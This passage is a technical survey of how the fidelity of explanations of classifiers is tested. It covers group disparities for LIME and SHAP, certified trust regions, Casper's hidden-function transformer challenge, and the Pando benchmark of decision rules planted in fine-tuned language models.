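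### Attempts to close the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to even out LIME's fidelity across groups by fitting each linear model twice, giving extra weight the second time to the points the first fit had misclassified. For the neural networks, this reduced the AUC gap on three of the four data sets, though only the improvement on Adult was statistically significant, at the lenient 10% level. For decision trees, they balanced the training data so that every group had the same number of examples. This didn't help on most data sets, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on intensive-care data.

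Changing the classifier had a larger effect. Training the law-school network to predict similar pass rates for all groups reduced the tree's mean gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but increased its gap in AUC from 5.8 to 7.0. The training also made the classifier less useful. When pushed close to equal pass rates, it predicted a pass for more than 99% of students, and a nearly constant classifier is easy to explain to everyone. An auditor who has to explain the bank's existing classifier can't change it.

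They also simulated an admissions officer who sees the classifier's prediction and an explanation. They estimated that unequal fidelity could cause over 200 wrong decisions among the more than 60,000 people who apply to law school each year. The estimate depends heavily on their assumptions that a good explanation raises the officer's accuracy from 90% to about 93% when the classifier is right, and lowers it from 68% to 65% when the classifier is wrong. They took the figures for good explanations from a study of beer reviews and chose the figures for poor explanations themselves.

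Newer studies confirm that explanation quality differs between groups, but they mostly use other measures. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compared six attribution methods across several models, data sets and quality metrics. Each method showed significant gender disparities in at least 49% of the combinations. SHAP showed them in 59%, so its perfect equality in the 2022 study does not extend to other tests.

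Work on language models has moved further from fidelity. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model to justify a decision and then its opposite, and measures how much the two texts differ for each group. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) narrowed the gap between groups in how plausible their explanations look, partly by training a model to match human reasons. A plausible explanation can still predict the classifier badly, so this result doesn't show that the fidelity gap narrowed. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that even equal attributions would not be enough, because groups may differ in how well they can understand and act on them.

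### Searching for the region where an explanation holds

Instead of choosing a region and measuring fidelity there, a tester can set the fidelity they require and look for the region that meets it. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, do this for a cube centred on the explained input. They define fidelity at a single point as

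1 − |classifier's score − explanation's score|,

and look for the largest cube in which every point reaches a threshold, usually 0.75. The search needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. It picks a trial cube and queries up to Q points in the part outside the largest cube accepted so far.
2. If every point reaches the threshold, it accepts the cube and tries a larger one, at most twice as wide.
3. If any point fails, it uses the worst one to set an upper limit, and next tries a width halfway between that limit and the last accepted cube.
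4. After a fixed number of rounds (ten in the experiments), it returns the largest accepted cube.

The simplest version draws the points uniformly. A second scatters clusters of points through the region, and a third uses more of its queries on the clusters where fidelity is lowest. The uniform version was good enough for up to about 100 features, while the third worked best for around 10,000 features.

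The guarantee concerns the chance of accepting a bad cube. Suppose the lowest fidelity in the cube is below the threshold by at least a margin ε. With uniform sampling, the chance that the search wrongly accepts it is at most

exp(−Q × v),

where v is the share of a sampled region in which fidelity is within ε of that minimum. If v is 0.1%, the limit is 37% with 1,000 queries and 0.005% with 10,000. Nobody knows v in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities they have sampled. If the explanation fails only in a tiny corner that no query reaches, the search will accept the cube and the estimate of v will be unreliable too.

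In a test with ten features, where the true half-width was 0.1, the second version returned 0.117 on average even with 10,000 queries. This error in width is small, but it gives a ten-dimensional cube almost five times the correct volume.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that the explanation predicts the same class as the classifier. If the classifier gives approval a probability of 0.6 and the explanation gives it 0.4, the two predict different classes, but fidelity is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. At that threshold, such conflicts can occur wherever the classifier's probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, which includes the area around the decision boundary. A tester who needs the classes to match can run the same search with a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

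Dhurandhar and colleagues found that LIME's regions were typically much wider than SHAP's. On one loan application, however, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 at the input, so it had no region, while SHAP had a small one. SHAP usually matches the classifier exactly at the input but less well around it, so comparing groups by region width could reveal differences that scoring SHAP at the input cannot.

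Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, search for boxes whose width can differ from feature to feature. The explanation must be faithful in at least 99% of a box's volume, with 99% confidence. They used the method to expose explanations that falsely gave an important feature no weight. The boxes were much narrower along that feature than when the classifier really ignored it. For this test they kept only inputs on which the classifier's confidence was at most 80%, since a false explanation may go unnoticed far from the boundary.

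*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) applies a similar idea to operating conditions. It certifies one set of conditions in which the prediction is reliable and another in which the explanation stays faithful and stable, because an explanation can fail while the prediction's certificate still holds.

### What each kind of region reveals

In the group B example, the two tests give different results for a member of B with an income of 45 when only income varies. A distance test finds no errors within 10 of that income and a disagreement rate of 12.5% within 20. A search that requires matching classes would return a half-width of about 15, because the explanation first fails at 60. For an applicant outside B with the same income, neither test finds any error.

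The distance test shows how quickly the explanation gets worse, and the search shows how far the applicant can rely on it. Neither shows that the problem is specific to group B unless the tester compares many applicants. The group test shows this immediately, but not which incomes are affected.

### Regions chosen after seeing the errors

A tester may also look at the errors first and then draw regions around them. This is a sensible way to find where an explanation fails, but the scores in those regions will be misleading. Suppose an explanation is wrong on 5% of inputs everywhere, and a tester divides 1,000 test points into 20 regions of 50. There is a 54% chance that at least one region will have an error rate of 12% or more, and an 80% chance that at least one will have no errors. The tester could report a serious weakness in the first region or perfect fidelity in the second, but both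 findings would be due to luck.

Testers who fix the regions before looking at the results can't draw them around chance errors. Groups such as men and women are easy to fix in advance, and so are shells at stated distances. Some bias remains if the tester then highlights the worst region, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large. The largest shortfall in the group study has this bias, especially with small groups. Balagopalan and colleagues reduced it by averaging results over repeated runs before taking the maximum.

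If the tester doesn't know in advance where to look, they can use one sample to find the region and another to score it. In the example, 90 fresh points from the apparently perfect region would reveal at least one error about 99% of the time. Havasi and colleagues build this step into their search. They propose a box using one set of points, then draw new points inside it and require the explanation to be faithful at every one. If it fails at any of them, they add those points to the first set, propose another box and test it on new points.

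Repeated attempts also increase the risk that a bad box will pass by chance. Havasi and colleagues keep the total chance of a false pass below 1% by making each successive test stricter. A single test at that level would need 459 points. With the correction, the first test needs about 500 and the hundredth about 1,300. Dhurandhar and colleagues also draw new points for every cube, but their bound does not adjust for the search using earlier results to choose each cube. A final test on fresh points throughout the returned cube would be a useful check.

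Fresh artificial points require only more queries to the classifier, but fresh real cases can be much harder to get, particularly for a small group. A tester who plans to search for weak regions should therefore set some real cases aside before starting.

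## A transformer with a hidden labelling function

When a classifier has only a few thousand possible inputs, a tester can run it on every one instead of drawing samples or choosing regions. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published such a classifier as a challenge in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs internally. He wrote a secret function that labels pairs of integers 0 or 1, then trained a small transformer on half of the pairs. Contestants had to recover the function's code and explain how the network worked. Casper writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the aim was to test interpretability methods on a problem their users had not picked themselves.

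The hidden function produced the training labels, but the network learned it imperfectly, so a correct description of the function may not correctly describe the network.

### The function and the network's mistakes

Both integers run from 0 to 112, which gives 12,769 pairs. The code, which Casper released after the challenge, computes a score z for each pair (x, y):

1. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after division by 8, and subtract 5.
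2. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
3. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
4. If y < 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.

The label is 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. On a plot with one row for each x, step 1 produces irregularly spaced horizontal bars, and steps 2 and 3 produce curved edges. In row 40, for example, step 1 gives −1, step 2 adds 3 when y exceeds 64, and step 3 subtracts 2 when y is at most 61. The label is therefore 0 up to y = 64 and 1 from y = 65.

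Integers don't allow arbitrarily small changes, so the boundary here has to be treated as a set of boundary pairs, such as (40, 64) and (40, 65). According to the code, 43 rows have the same label throughout, 50 switch labels once and 20 switch twice, for a total of 90 switches.

Casper reported that the network got 97.27% of the held-out half right and that its mistakes all lay near curved parts of the boundary. Casper derived this percentage by assuming a perfect score on the training half. A direct count gave 99.7% on the training half and 97.5% on the held-out half, or 98.6% of the whole table, with about 180 mistakes in total.

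As an explanation of the network, the secret function would be wrong on exactly those 180 pairs, but its fidelity on the held-out half would still be about 97%. The 180 mistakes average two for each of the 90 switches, about what one would see if the network typically misplaced each cut-off by two integers. At most 900 pairs, or 7% of the table, lie within five places of a switch in the same row. If all the mistakes are among them, the function and the network disagree on at least 20% of those pairs.

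A uniform sample of 90 pairs would miss every mistake about 28% of the time. With only 12,769 inputs, a tester can avoid that risk by running the network and the explanation on all of them and plotting where they differ. The plot shows whether the errors fill whole rows or cluster at the cut-offs. Exhaustive checking soon becomes impractical as the number of integers grows, since using five instead of two would give 18 billion inputs.

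### Two filters and an AND

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out most of the network's mechanism in about 24 hours. The network receives three tokens: x, y and a third that never changes. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then copies information from the first two positions to the third, where a layer of 1,024 neurons, the MLP, processes it. The network's answer is the output at the third position.

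Attention normally gives x and y different weights for different inputs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced these weights with their averages, and the altered network gave the same answer as the original on 92.9% of pairs. They took this as a sign that the variation in attention was mostly noise, and analysed the simpler network.

With attention fixed, the state at the third position is a constant plus one list of numbers that depends on x and another that depends on y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that only two directions in this 128-dimensional space mattered much. Each acts as a filter that is on or off:

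filter 1 is on if a(x) + b(y) > s,

filter 2 is on if c(x) + d(y) > t,

and the network outputs 1 if both are on. Here a, b, c and d are tables with one number for each integer, and s and t are fixed thresholds. The embeddings and the averaged attention supply the tables, and the MLP performs the AND.

They tested the second half of this account, from the filters to the output, with causal scrubbing. This method replaces parts of the network's internal state that should not matter, if the explanation is right, with values taken from other inputs. They replaced the other 126 directions, and swapped each filter's value for another on the same side of its threshold. Where one filter was off, they also let the other take any value, since an AND is already false at that point. With all these replacements at once, 94.1% of the outputs were still right. (Their write-up measures this against the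 unaltered network in one place and against the secret function in another, but the choice can change the figure by at most 1.4 percentage points.)

The tables a, b, c and d follow no evident formula. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had stored the training labels in compressed form and used these to fill in most of the other labels. The network would then contain no copy of Casper's code, and they argued that recovering the code from the weights would be intractable.

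Even with perfect data, a contestant could not have recovered all of Casper's code, only a program that gives the same labels. The score before step 4 is always a whole number, so adding 5 instead of 5.5 would give the same label for every pair.

### What the solution left unexplained

Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" because the challenge had asked for the function's code, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had instead made a strong case that nobody could extract it. He took this as a warning that if networks often interpolate between training examples rather than learn a compact program, researchers who search them for such programs will often be disappointed. A good understanding of a network may then teach them little about its subject. The warning is fair for anyone who hopes to learn the rule behind the data, but an auditor who only wants to know what the network does doesn't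 need the code.

Casper's other complaint, which matters more for an auditor, was that the solution didn't explain why the network erred near the curves when it had learned the horizontal bars so well. Fixing the attention weights was too coarse a simplification to explain these errors, because it changed the output on about 900 pairs, five times as many as the network gets wrong.

Gaps in the training data probably explain some of the network's mistakes. The bars depend only on x, and each value of x appears in about 56 training pairs, which is plenty to learn a row's general pattern. But the network can locate a cut-off only from the few pairs next to it. With half the pairs held out at random, about two held-out pairs lie between the nearest training examples on either side of a typical cut-off. A model that fitted every training pair and guessed the cut-off at random within each gap would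 make roughly 75 mistakes. The network makes more than twice as many, so it also fails to use some of the information in the training data.

*Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (Goldstein, 2023) suggests that that failure might lie in the values the network learns for y. The network may learn a cut-off for each x and compare it with its learned value for y, but these learned values may not rise steadily as y goes from 0 to 112. Two neighbouring values of y can then be in the wrong order, which gives a wrong label next to a cut-off but does not affect the label far from one.

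Goldstein's later analysis also casts doubt on the claim that attention contributed only noise. When two of the eight attention heads kept their normal behaviour and the other six stayed fixed, agreement with the original network rose from 92.9% to 98.9%. Noise would be unlikely to have such a large effect in two heads and so little in the rest. Goldstein thinks these two heads carry information about y, which would make them a natural place to look for the cause of the boundary errors.

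### The better predictor can be the worse explanation

Goldstein built a transformer by hand to find out whether a network could work by comparing y with stored cut-offs. For row 40 it stores 64.5 and subtracts this from y, so the result is negative when y is 64 or less and positive when y is 65 or more. Rows with two switches need more than one stored value. The transformer reproduces the secret function on every pair, and therefore agrees with Casper's network on 98.6% of them.

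| Predictor of the trained network's output | Agreement over all pairs | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The secret function | 98.6% | The code behind the training labels |
| Goldstein's hand-built transformer | 98.6% | Weights set by hand to reproduce the secret function |
| Two filters and an AND | 91.5% | The trained network's weights, with attention fixed |
| Four of the network's own MLP neurons | 98.7% | The trained network's activity |

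The two filters have the lowest fidelity in the table, although Heimersheim and Hobbhahn derived them from the network's weights. The secret function predicts the network's outputs much better, but contains no information about its embeddings, attention or neurons. Ranking these candidates by fidelity alone would therefore place the secret function above an account of what happens inside the network.

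The table's last row comes from Goldstein's later analysis. One of the four neurons pushes whole rows towards 1, another pushes the right-hand part of some rows towards 1, and the other two push the left-hand or right-hand part towards 0. The 98.7% score covers every possible input, so it isn't the result of a lucky sample. But Goldstein chose these four neurons from 1,024, and other sets might score as well, so the result doesn't show that the network relies mainly on these four.

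Goldstein also fitted a linear model to the hand-built transformer's state just after the attention layer and checked how well it predicted the final output. The linear model was right on 75.5% of pairs, compared with 85.2% for Casper's network, which made Goldstein less confident that the two networks worked in the same way. A second hand-built version, which moved some of the subtraction into the attention layer and made compensating changes elsewhere, scored 84.0%. The two hand-built versions apply the same rule, so comparing their outputs could not tell them apart. The second version's score is weak evidence that Casper's network also does its subtraction in the attention layer, because many different internal states could give a linear model a score of about 84% or 85%.

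### Many mechanisms for the same outputs

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can fit a network perfectly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every part that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error when run alone. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, all with a fidelity of 100% and most of them incompatible with one another.

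Tests that intervene inside the network are stricter, but more than one explanation passed them too. Méloux and colleagues searched a network for parts that might implement either of two XOR algorithms. To test a part, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value for another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Causal scrubbing relies on similar replacements, so the 94.1% that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn obtained supports their account but doesn't rule out others.

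XOR has only four distinct inputs, and such a simple task may exaggerate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Casper's function has 12,769 inputs, so it should constrain a network more. But larger networks had many more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and Casper's network has 1,024 neurons in its MLP alone. Méloux and colleagues add that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

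A tester who does care about the mechanism can next score each stage of an explanation separately. This means checking that the explanation's intermediate values match the network's, and that the network still gives the same output when those values replace its own. The published figures for Casper's network allow a rough version of this test. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn read the two filter values directly from the full network, the AND rule predicted 97.4% of its outputs. When they calculated the values from x and y with attention fixed, agreement fell to 91.5%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the first stage, which their causal scrubbing did not cover. Scoring each stage also guards against errors that cancel, where two wrong stages still produce the right output.

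Researchers have not agreed on how much of this checking a mechanistic claim needs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say the field's standards are still evolving and point to recent calls for claims that others can reproduce and potentially refute. Some newer tests grade descriptions of a network's parts as well as its outputs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses partly synthetic transformers for this, because an AI agent may recall the published explanation of a well-known network. In a further case study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the 10 components of a circuit that adds three numbers in the language model Llama-3-8b.

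## Pando: recovering planted decision rules from language models

Casper's challenge used one small transformer and one hidden function. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted hidden rules in 720 language models to compare explanation methods across many rules of varying difficulty. Each rule is a decision tree, and each explanation is a short rule in words. Because the researchers know the tree, they can check whether an explanation predicts the model's answers and whether it names the fields those answers depend on. Some explanations do well on one check and badly on the other.

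### How Pando plants and tests a rule

In the car-purchase scenario, the model reads a one-sentence description of a car and answers "yes" or "no" to whether to buy it. Five of the description's ten fields have two possible values (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition), and the other five are whole numbers (year, horsepower, miles per gallon (mpg), seats and price). Zhong and colleagues draw each number uniformly from its range, such as 10 to 60 for mpg and $5,000 to $100,000 for price. Two other scenarios, about choosing films and flagging policy violations, have the same format.

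Pando builds each decision tree from d randomly chosen fields, where d is the tree's depth and ranges from 1 to 4. Every path tests each of those fields once, and numerical thresholds lie near the middle of the range. Each path ends in a randomly assigned "yes" or "no", with the overall share of "yes" kept between 40% and 60%. Pando then fine-tunes Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on 100,000 examples labelled by the tree, and keeps the fine-tuned model only if it gets more than 95% of validation inputs right.

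A third of the models learn only to answer. Another third learn to add the true reason, and the rest learn to add a false reason about fields that the tree ignores. The test has four steps:

1. Zhong and colleagues draw 100 inputs and show an agent ten of them with the model's answers.
2. The agent may also receive the output of one interpretability tool, computed on the same ten inputs.
3. A large language model, GPT-5.1, writes a rule from this information.
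4. A second one, GPT-4.1, applies the rule to the other 90 inputs.

The score is the share of those 90 on which the rule's prediction matches the fine-tuned model's answer. Zhong and colleagues call this accuracy, but it measures the written rule's fidelity to the model. They state in the project's code repository that half of the 100 inputs have the answer "yes" and half "no", so the inputs are not quite a uniform sample.

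### Accuracy and field F1

Field F1 applies the F1 score, used earlier for counterfactuals, to the fields in a rule. Precision is the share of the rule's fields that are relevant to the planted tree, and recall is the share of relevant fields that the rule includes. A field is relevant if giving it random new values, with the others fixed, changes the output more than 1% of the time.

Field F1 does not account for thresholds or directions. If the tree outputs "yes" for cars with an mpg of at most 35, a rule that outputs "yes" only above 35 has a field F1 of 100% and an accuracy of 0%.

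Each cell of the table gives accuracy and then field F1, in per cent, for models that learned only to answer. The averages cover all three scenarios.

| Information beyond the ten inputs | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 96.6, 98.6 | 90.4, 90.2 | 70.9, 67.9 | 60.8, 56.7 | 79.7, 78.4 |
| Gradient | 96.6, 97.5 | 87.7, 83.7 | 68.5, 64.9 | 58.6, 48.3 | 77.9, 73.6 |
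| The model's continuation of "yes/no, because" | 97.0, 97.8 | 87.1, 79.3 | 64.2, 44.8 | 57.3, 40.9 | 76.4, 65.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.1, 91.7 | 81.3, 72.3 | 65.9, 50.6 | 58.0, 38.0 | 74.9, 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 94.6, 92.8 | 82.8, 74.4 | 64.6, 48.8 | 56.6, 32.3 | 74.6, 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3, 86.2 | 79.2, 70.0 | 65.0, 48.0 | 57.2, 37.3 | 73.3, 60.2 |
| Nothing (black-box baseline) | 94.4, 92.5 | 83.9, 75.5 | 64.5, 44.5 | 57.2, 34.0 | 75.0, 61.6 |

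The gradient method works backwards from the answer to measure how sensitive it is to each input word. Relevance patching also works backwards, but with modified rules for passing influence through the layers. For each method, Zhong and colleagues add up the scores of the words in each field. The logit lens translates the network's intermediate states into words. A sparse autoencoder splits those states into labelled features, and circuit tracing maps how such features affect one another.

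Relevance patching beats the baseline by 4.7 percentage points in accuracy and 16.8 in field F1. The last three tools in the table do no better than the baseline on accuracy and hardly better on field F1. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores for the five two-valued car fields. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only about 2% for the logit lens. The field's identity, regardless of the rule, explained 47% of the variation in logit-lens scores. Those scores mostly reflect that the text is about cars with brands and prices, which is true whatever the rule.

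For models that had learned to add true reasons, the continuation was the most useful extra information, raising accuracy from the baseline's 73.0% to 81.8%. Zhong and colleagues cut it off after ten tokens, which is too short for three or four conditions with thresholds, so a longer continuation might have helped more. For models that had learned to add false reasons, the continuation lowered accuracy from the baseline's 75.0% to 73.1%.

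In a recap of the *Pando* project, one of the researchers trusts the negative results more than the positive ones. The fields that decide the answer appear as separate words in the input, which suits methods that score words. In a real audit, the deciding feature may not correspond to any one word.

### Do threshold errors hide the gain?

Zhong and colleagues argue that accuracy understates what relevance patching contributes, because rules with the right fields still have the wrong thresholds. A tree of depth d uses d fields but contains 2^d − 1 tests (15 at depth 4), each of which can have its own threshold. The gain in field F1 grows from 6.1 points at depth 1 to 22.7 at depth 4, while the gain in accuracy peaks at about 6.5 points at depths 2 and 3 and drops to 3.6 at depth 4.

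At depth 1, relevance patching falls 3.4 points short of perfect accuracy, and threshold errors can account for most of that shortfall. Ten uniform inputs leave a gap around the true threshold, and a rule that puts its threshold in the middle of the gap will be wrong on about 4.5% of inputs on average. Half of the fields have no threshold, so the average error over all fields is a little over 2%.

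Zhong and colleagues give one such example, from an agent that an automated search developed from these methods. Among the ten cars shown, the highest mpg with a "yes" was 30 and the lowest with a "no" was 35. GPT-5.1 wrote "yes if mpg is at most 32", which scored 97%. Any threshold from 30 to 34 fit the ten inputs equally well, so the agent had no way to choose the right one.

At depth 4, threshold errors cannot explain all of the agent's mistakes. Zhong and colleagues report that rules written with relevance patching had a precision of 80.8% but a recall of only 46.2%, so they left out more than half of the fields that mattered. The agent also has too few examples. A tree of depth 4 has 16 paths, and ten random inputs follow only seven or eight different ones on average. Even an agent that knew every field and threshold would have to guess the answers on the remaining paths, and would score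 about 74% if half of its guesses were right.

A printed rule for a tree of depth 3 shows the same kind of failure. The tree depends on colour, horsepower and drivetrain, but the recovered rule was "yes" for white cars with front-wheel drive and "no" for the rest. It scored 75%. The rule omits horsepower, the tree's only numerical field, so its error isn't a misplaced threshold.

A low score can therefore come from a missing field, a misplaced threshold or a wrong answer at the end of a path. Field F1 detects only the missing field, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between the three errors.

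### Five rules for one model

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reran Pando's test on the 80 car-purchase models that had learned only to answer. They also ran the relevance-patching agent five times on each of two models to see how much the result varied. For a depth-1 tree on the car's year, all five runs recovered the same rule with the exact threshold and scored 100%. For a depth-3 tree on mpg, interior and horsepower, the five runs produced the rules below. The last column gives each rule's field F1, as defined by Zhong and colleagues.

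| Run | The rule predicts "yes" for | Accuracy | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloth interior and price up to $80,000, or leather and $25,000 to $55,000 | 76% | 40% |
| 2 | Cloth and price below $80,000, or leather, price below $60,000 and mpg below 30 | 87% | 67% |
| 3 | Cars with an odd number of these: cloth interior, used condition, front-wheel drive | 47% | 33% |
| 4 | mpg of 18 to 27 or 40 to 45 | 57% | 50% |
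| 5 | Cloth and price below $80,000, or leather and $25,000 to $60,000 | 77% | 40% |

None of the rules mentions horsepower, and the best three all rely on price, which the planted tree doesn't use. The two measures also rank the rules differently. The fourth run has a higher field F1 than the first and fifth, because the only field in its rule is one the planted tree uses, but its accuracy is about 20 points lower.

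The second rule's 87% fidelity is partly luck. The tree's output doesn't change with price, but for cars with a cloth interior, the rule predicts "yes" at only 79% of prices, so it can match the tree on at most 79% of those cars. For cars with leather and an mpg below 30, the limit is 58%. For other leather cars, the rule always predicts "no" and could match the tree every time. Weighted by how common these cars are, these limits give a maximum fidelity of about 81% on uniform inputs. A rule at that limit would have roughly a 12% chance of scoring 87% or more on 90 inputs.

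The first and fifth rules have limits of about 74% and 71%, and their results also exceed those limits. If all five runs used the same 90 inputs, price probably correlated with the answer by chance in that sample.

A larger uniform sample would remove the luck, and it would be easy to get because the project's repository includes 2,000 scored inputs for each model. But a rule with a false field in every clause and a true field missing could still score about 81% on it. Wang and colleagues repeated every trial five times and averaged the middle three scores to reduce the variation between runs, which makes the estimate steadier but the test no stricter.

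### How far a single field gets

Wang and colleagues also tested the simplest possible rules by searching, for each model, for the single-field rule that best matched the answers to all 100 inputs. The table compares these rules' average accuracy with that of two agents on the same scenario. The agents' depth-4 figures are calculated from their averages over all depths.

| Depth | Best one-field rule | Trees that one field matches exactly | Relevance patching | Black-box baseline |
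|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 | 91.2% | 76.3% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 | 72.3% | 65.6% |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 | about 60% | about 57% |

Half of the depth-2 trees need only one field, although Zhong and colleagues say that their design makes each rule depend on exactly d fields. This happens because the answers at the ends of the paths are random. A depth-2 tree has four paths, and the limit on the share of "yes" means that two must end in "yes" and two in "no", which leaves six possible arrangements. In two of them, the first field alone decides the answer. In two more, the second field alone decides it, provided that both branches split it at the same point. The last two always need both fields.

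At depth 3, a score of 80% could mean that the agent has recovered most of the tree or only one useful field. Relevance patching's 72.3% is even weaker evidence that the agent found how the three fields combine. At depth 2, relevance patching scored 91.2%, well above what one field can achieve, which means many of the agent's rules must have captured both fields.

The one-field rules had an unfair advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose them using the answers to all 100 inputs, while the agents saw the answers to only ten. Even if the answers were random, searching ten fields and all their thresholds would typically find a rule that fits roughly 60% of 100 inputs. The 70.5% at depth 4 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the column is best read as an upper limit on what a one-field rule could score.

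Agents also tended to score higher on easier rules. Among trees of the same depth, the rank correlation between the best one-field accuracy and an agent's accuracy was 0.76 for the baseline and 0.59 for relevance patching. The baseline also scored higher on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, although it uses nothing from the model except ten correct answers. Wang and colleagues explain that simple rules are easier to recover and do less damage to the model when installed. This misleading correlation disappeared once they controlled for one-field accuracy.

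Another of their depth-3 models shows how little field F1 reveals about a rule's usefulness. Its tree uses brand, seats and price. On random inputs, the answer was "no" for 84% of BMWs and "yes" for 85% of Toyotas, so brand alone predicts about 84% of answers. In four of five runs with the logit lens, however, the agent wrote a rule based only on price, which scored 56%. A brand-only rule and a price-only rule have the same field F1, 50%, because each names one of the three fields. (A figure caption in the same paper gives price, at about 56%, as the best single field for this model, which conflicts with the figures for brand.)

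After Wang and colleagues retrained the model with a method that does less damage to its other abilities, four of five runs produced rules that used both brand and price. These rules have a field F1 of 80%, but their accuracy was only 74% to 77%, lower than that of a rule using brand alone. One of them predicted "no" only for BMWs that cost at least $50,000, so it got many of the cheaper BMWs wrong. This supports Zhong and colleagues' view that naming more of the right fields doesn't necessarily raise accuracy, though here the error comes as much from how the rule combines the fields as from any threshold.

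### Inputs that the test leaves out

Pando keeps only evaluation inputs on which the fine-tuned model follows its planted tree, which makes the tree a fair answer key. Zhong and colleagues don't report where the excluded inputs lie, so it is only a plausible inference that many are near thresholds, as they were for Casper's transformer.

Suppose the tree gives "yes" up to an mpg of 35, but the model has learned to give "yes" up to 37. The two differ on 2 of the 51 possible values, or 3.9% of inputs, so the model passes the 95% requirement. The filter removes all cars with an mpg of 36 or 37, which make up a third of the cars within three values of the planted cut. An explanation with its threshold at 35 and one with its threshold at 37 would then both score 100%, although only the second describes the model. Without the filter, the first would score 96.1%.

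If the inference is right, Pando's accuracy measures fidelity to the planted tree more than fidelity to the model, and the two differ mostly at the decision boundary. The repository's 2,000 scored inputs per model would allow a direct check. A model that is wrong on 4% of them makes 80 errors, enough to see whether they cluster near thresholds.

Even before filtering, the uniform sample contains few cars near a price threshold. About 2% of cars are priced within $1,000 of a given threshold, or about two of the 90 held-out inputs. If the price test comes third on its path, only a quarter of cars reach it, so most test sets would contain no car that is both near the threshold and affected by it.

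Scores also depend on whether the test includes inputs the agent has already seen. On the project's website, Zhong and colleagues report 81.7% for relevance patching and 77.5% for the baseline, compared with 79.7% and 75.0% in the paper. They label the website figures held-out accuracy, but the figures match what one would get by adding the ten visible inputs to the test and counting them all as correct. If that is how they were calculated, the added inputs raise both scores and narrow the gap from 4.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

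### Pairs that test one threshold at a time

A planted tree makes a stricter test possible, because the tester knows where every threshold is. The following test is an illustration, not an experiment that anyone has reported. Take a small tree for cars:

- With a cloth interior, the answer is "yes" if mpg is at most 40.
- With a leather interior, the answer is "yes" if mpg is at least 50.

Suppose the model follows this tree exactly. The tester makes two kinds of boundary pair, and an explanation passes a pair only if it predicts both answers correctly. The first kind crosses one of the tree's thresholds and keeps all other fields fixed. For example, two cars might both have cloth interiors and a price of $50,000, but one gets 40 mpg and the other gets 41. The second kind crosses a threshold that appears in the explanation but not in the tree. The table shows the results of both tests for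 three explanations, each with one error.

| Error in the explanation | Fidelity on uniform inputs | Cloth, mpg 40 and 41 | Leather, mpg 49 and 50 | Pair at a threshold only the explanation has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the cloth threshold at 37 | 97.1% | Fails | Passes | Cloth, mpg 37 and 38: fails |
| Predicts "no" for all leather interiors | 89.2% | Passes | Fails | No such threshold |
| Adds the condition that price is below $90,000 | 95.7% | Passes | Passes | Cloth, mpg 25, price $89,999 and $90,000: fails |

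On 90 uniform inputs, the tester would expect about three, ten and four errors, which would not directly show their cause. The pairs identify the cause by which kind fails. An explanation with a misplaced threshold fails both kinds, because it misses the real change and predicts one where there is none. The missing leather clause is detected only by a pair at the true threshold, and the invented price condition only by a pair at the claimed threshold. As with the earlier classifier with a false rectangle, this is why the tester should sample near the explanation's boundary as well as the classifier's.

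The other fields should vary from pair to pair. If the tester draws prices at random instead of fixing them at $50,000, the third explanation fails on about one in ten of the pairs at true thresholds. All the failures have prices of $90,000 or more, which points to the invented condition.

The same method would have quickly exposed the flaws in the rule that scored 87%. For a car with a cloth interior, the rule's prediction changes between $79,999 and $80,000, but the planted tree gives the same answer at both prices. Two queries to the model would show that the price condition is wrong for cloth interiors. The rule also ignores horsepower, so it fails on every pair where changing only the horsepower changes the model's answer.

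A depth-4 tree has at most 15 tests, so ten pairs for each would take at most 300 queries. Some tests make no difference because both branches lead to the same answers, so the tester can skip them. When two thresholds on the same field are close together, the two inputs in a pair must be close enough that only one threshold lies between them.

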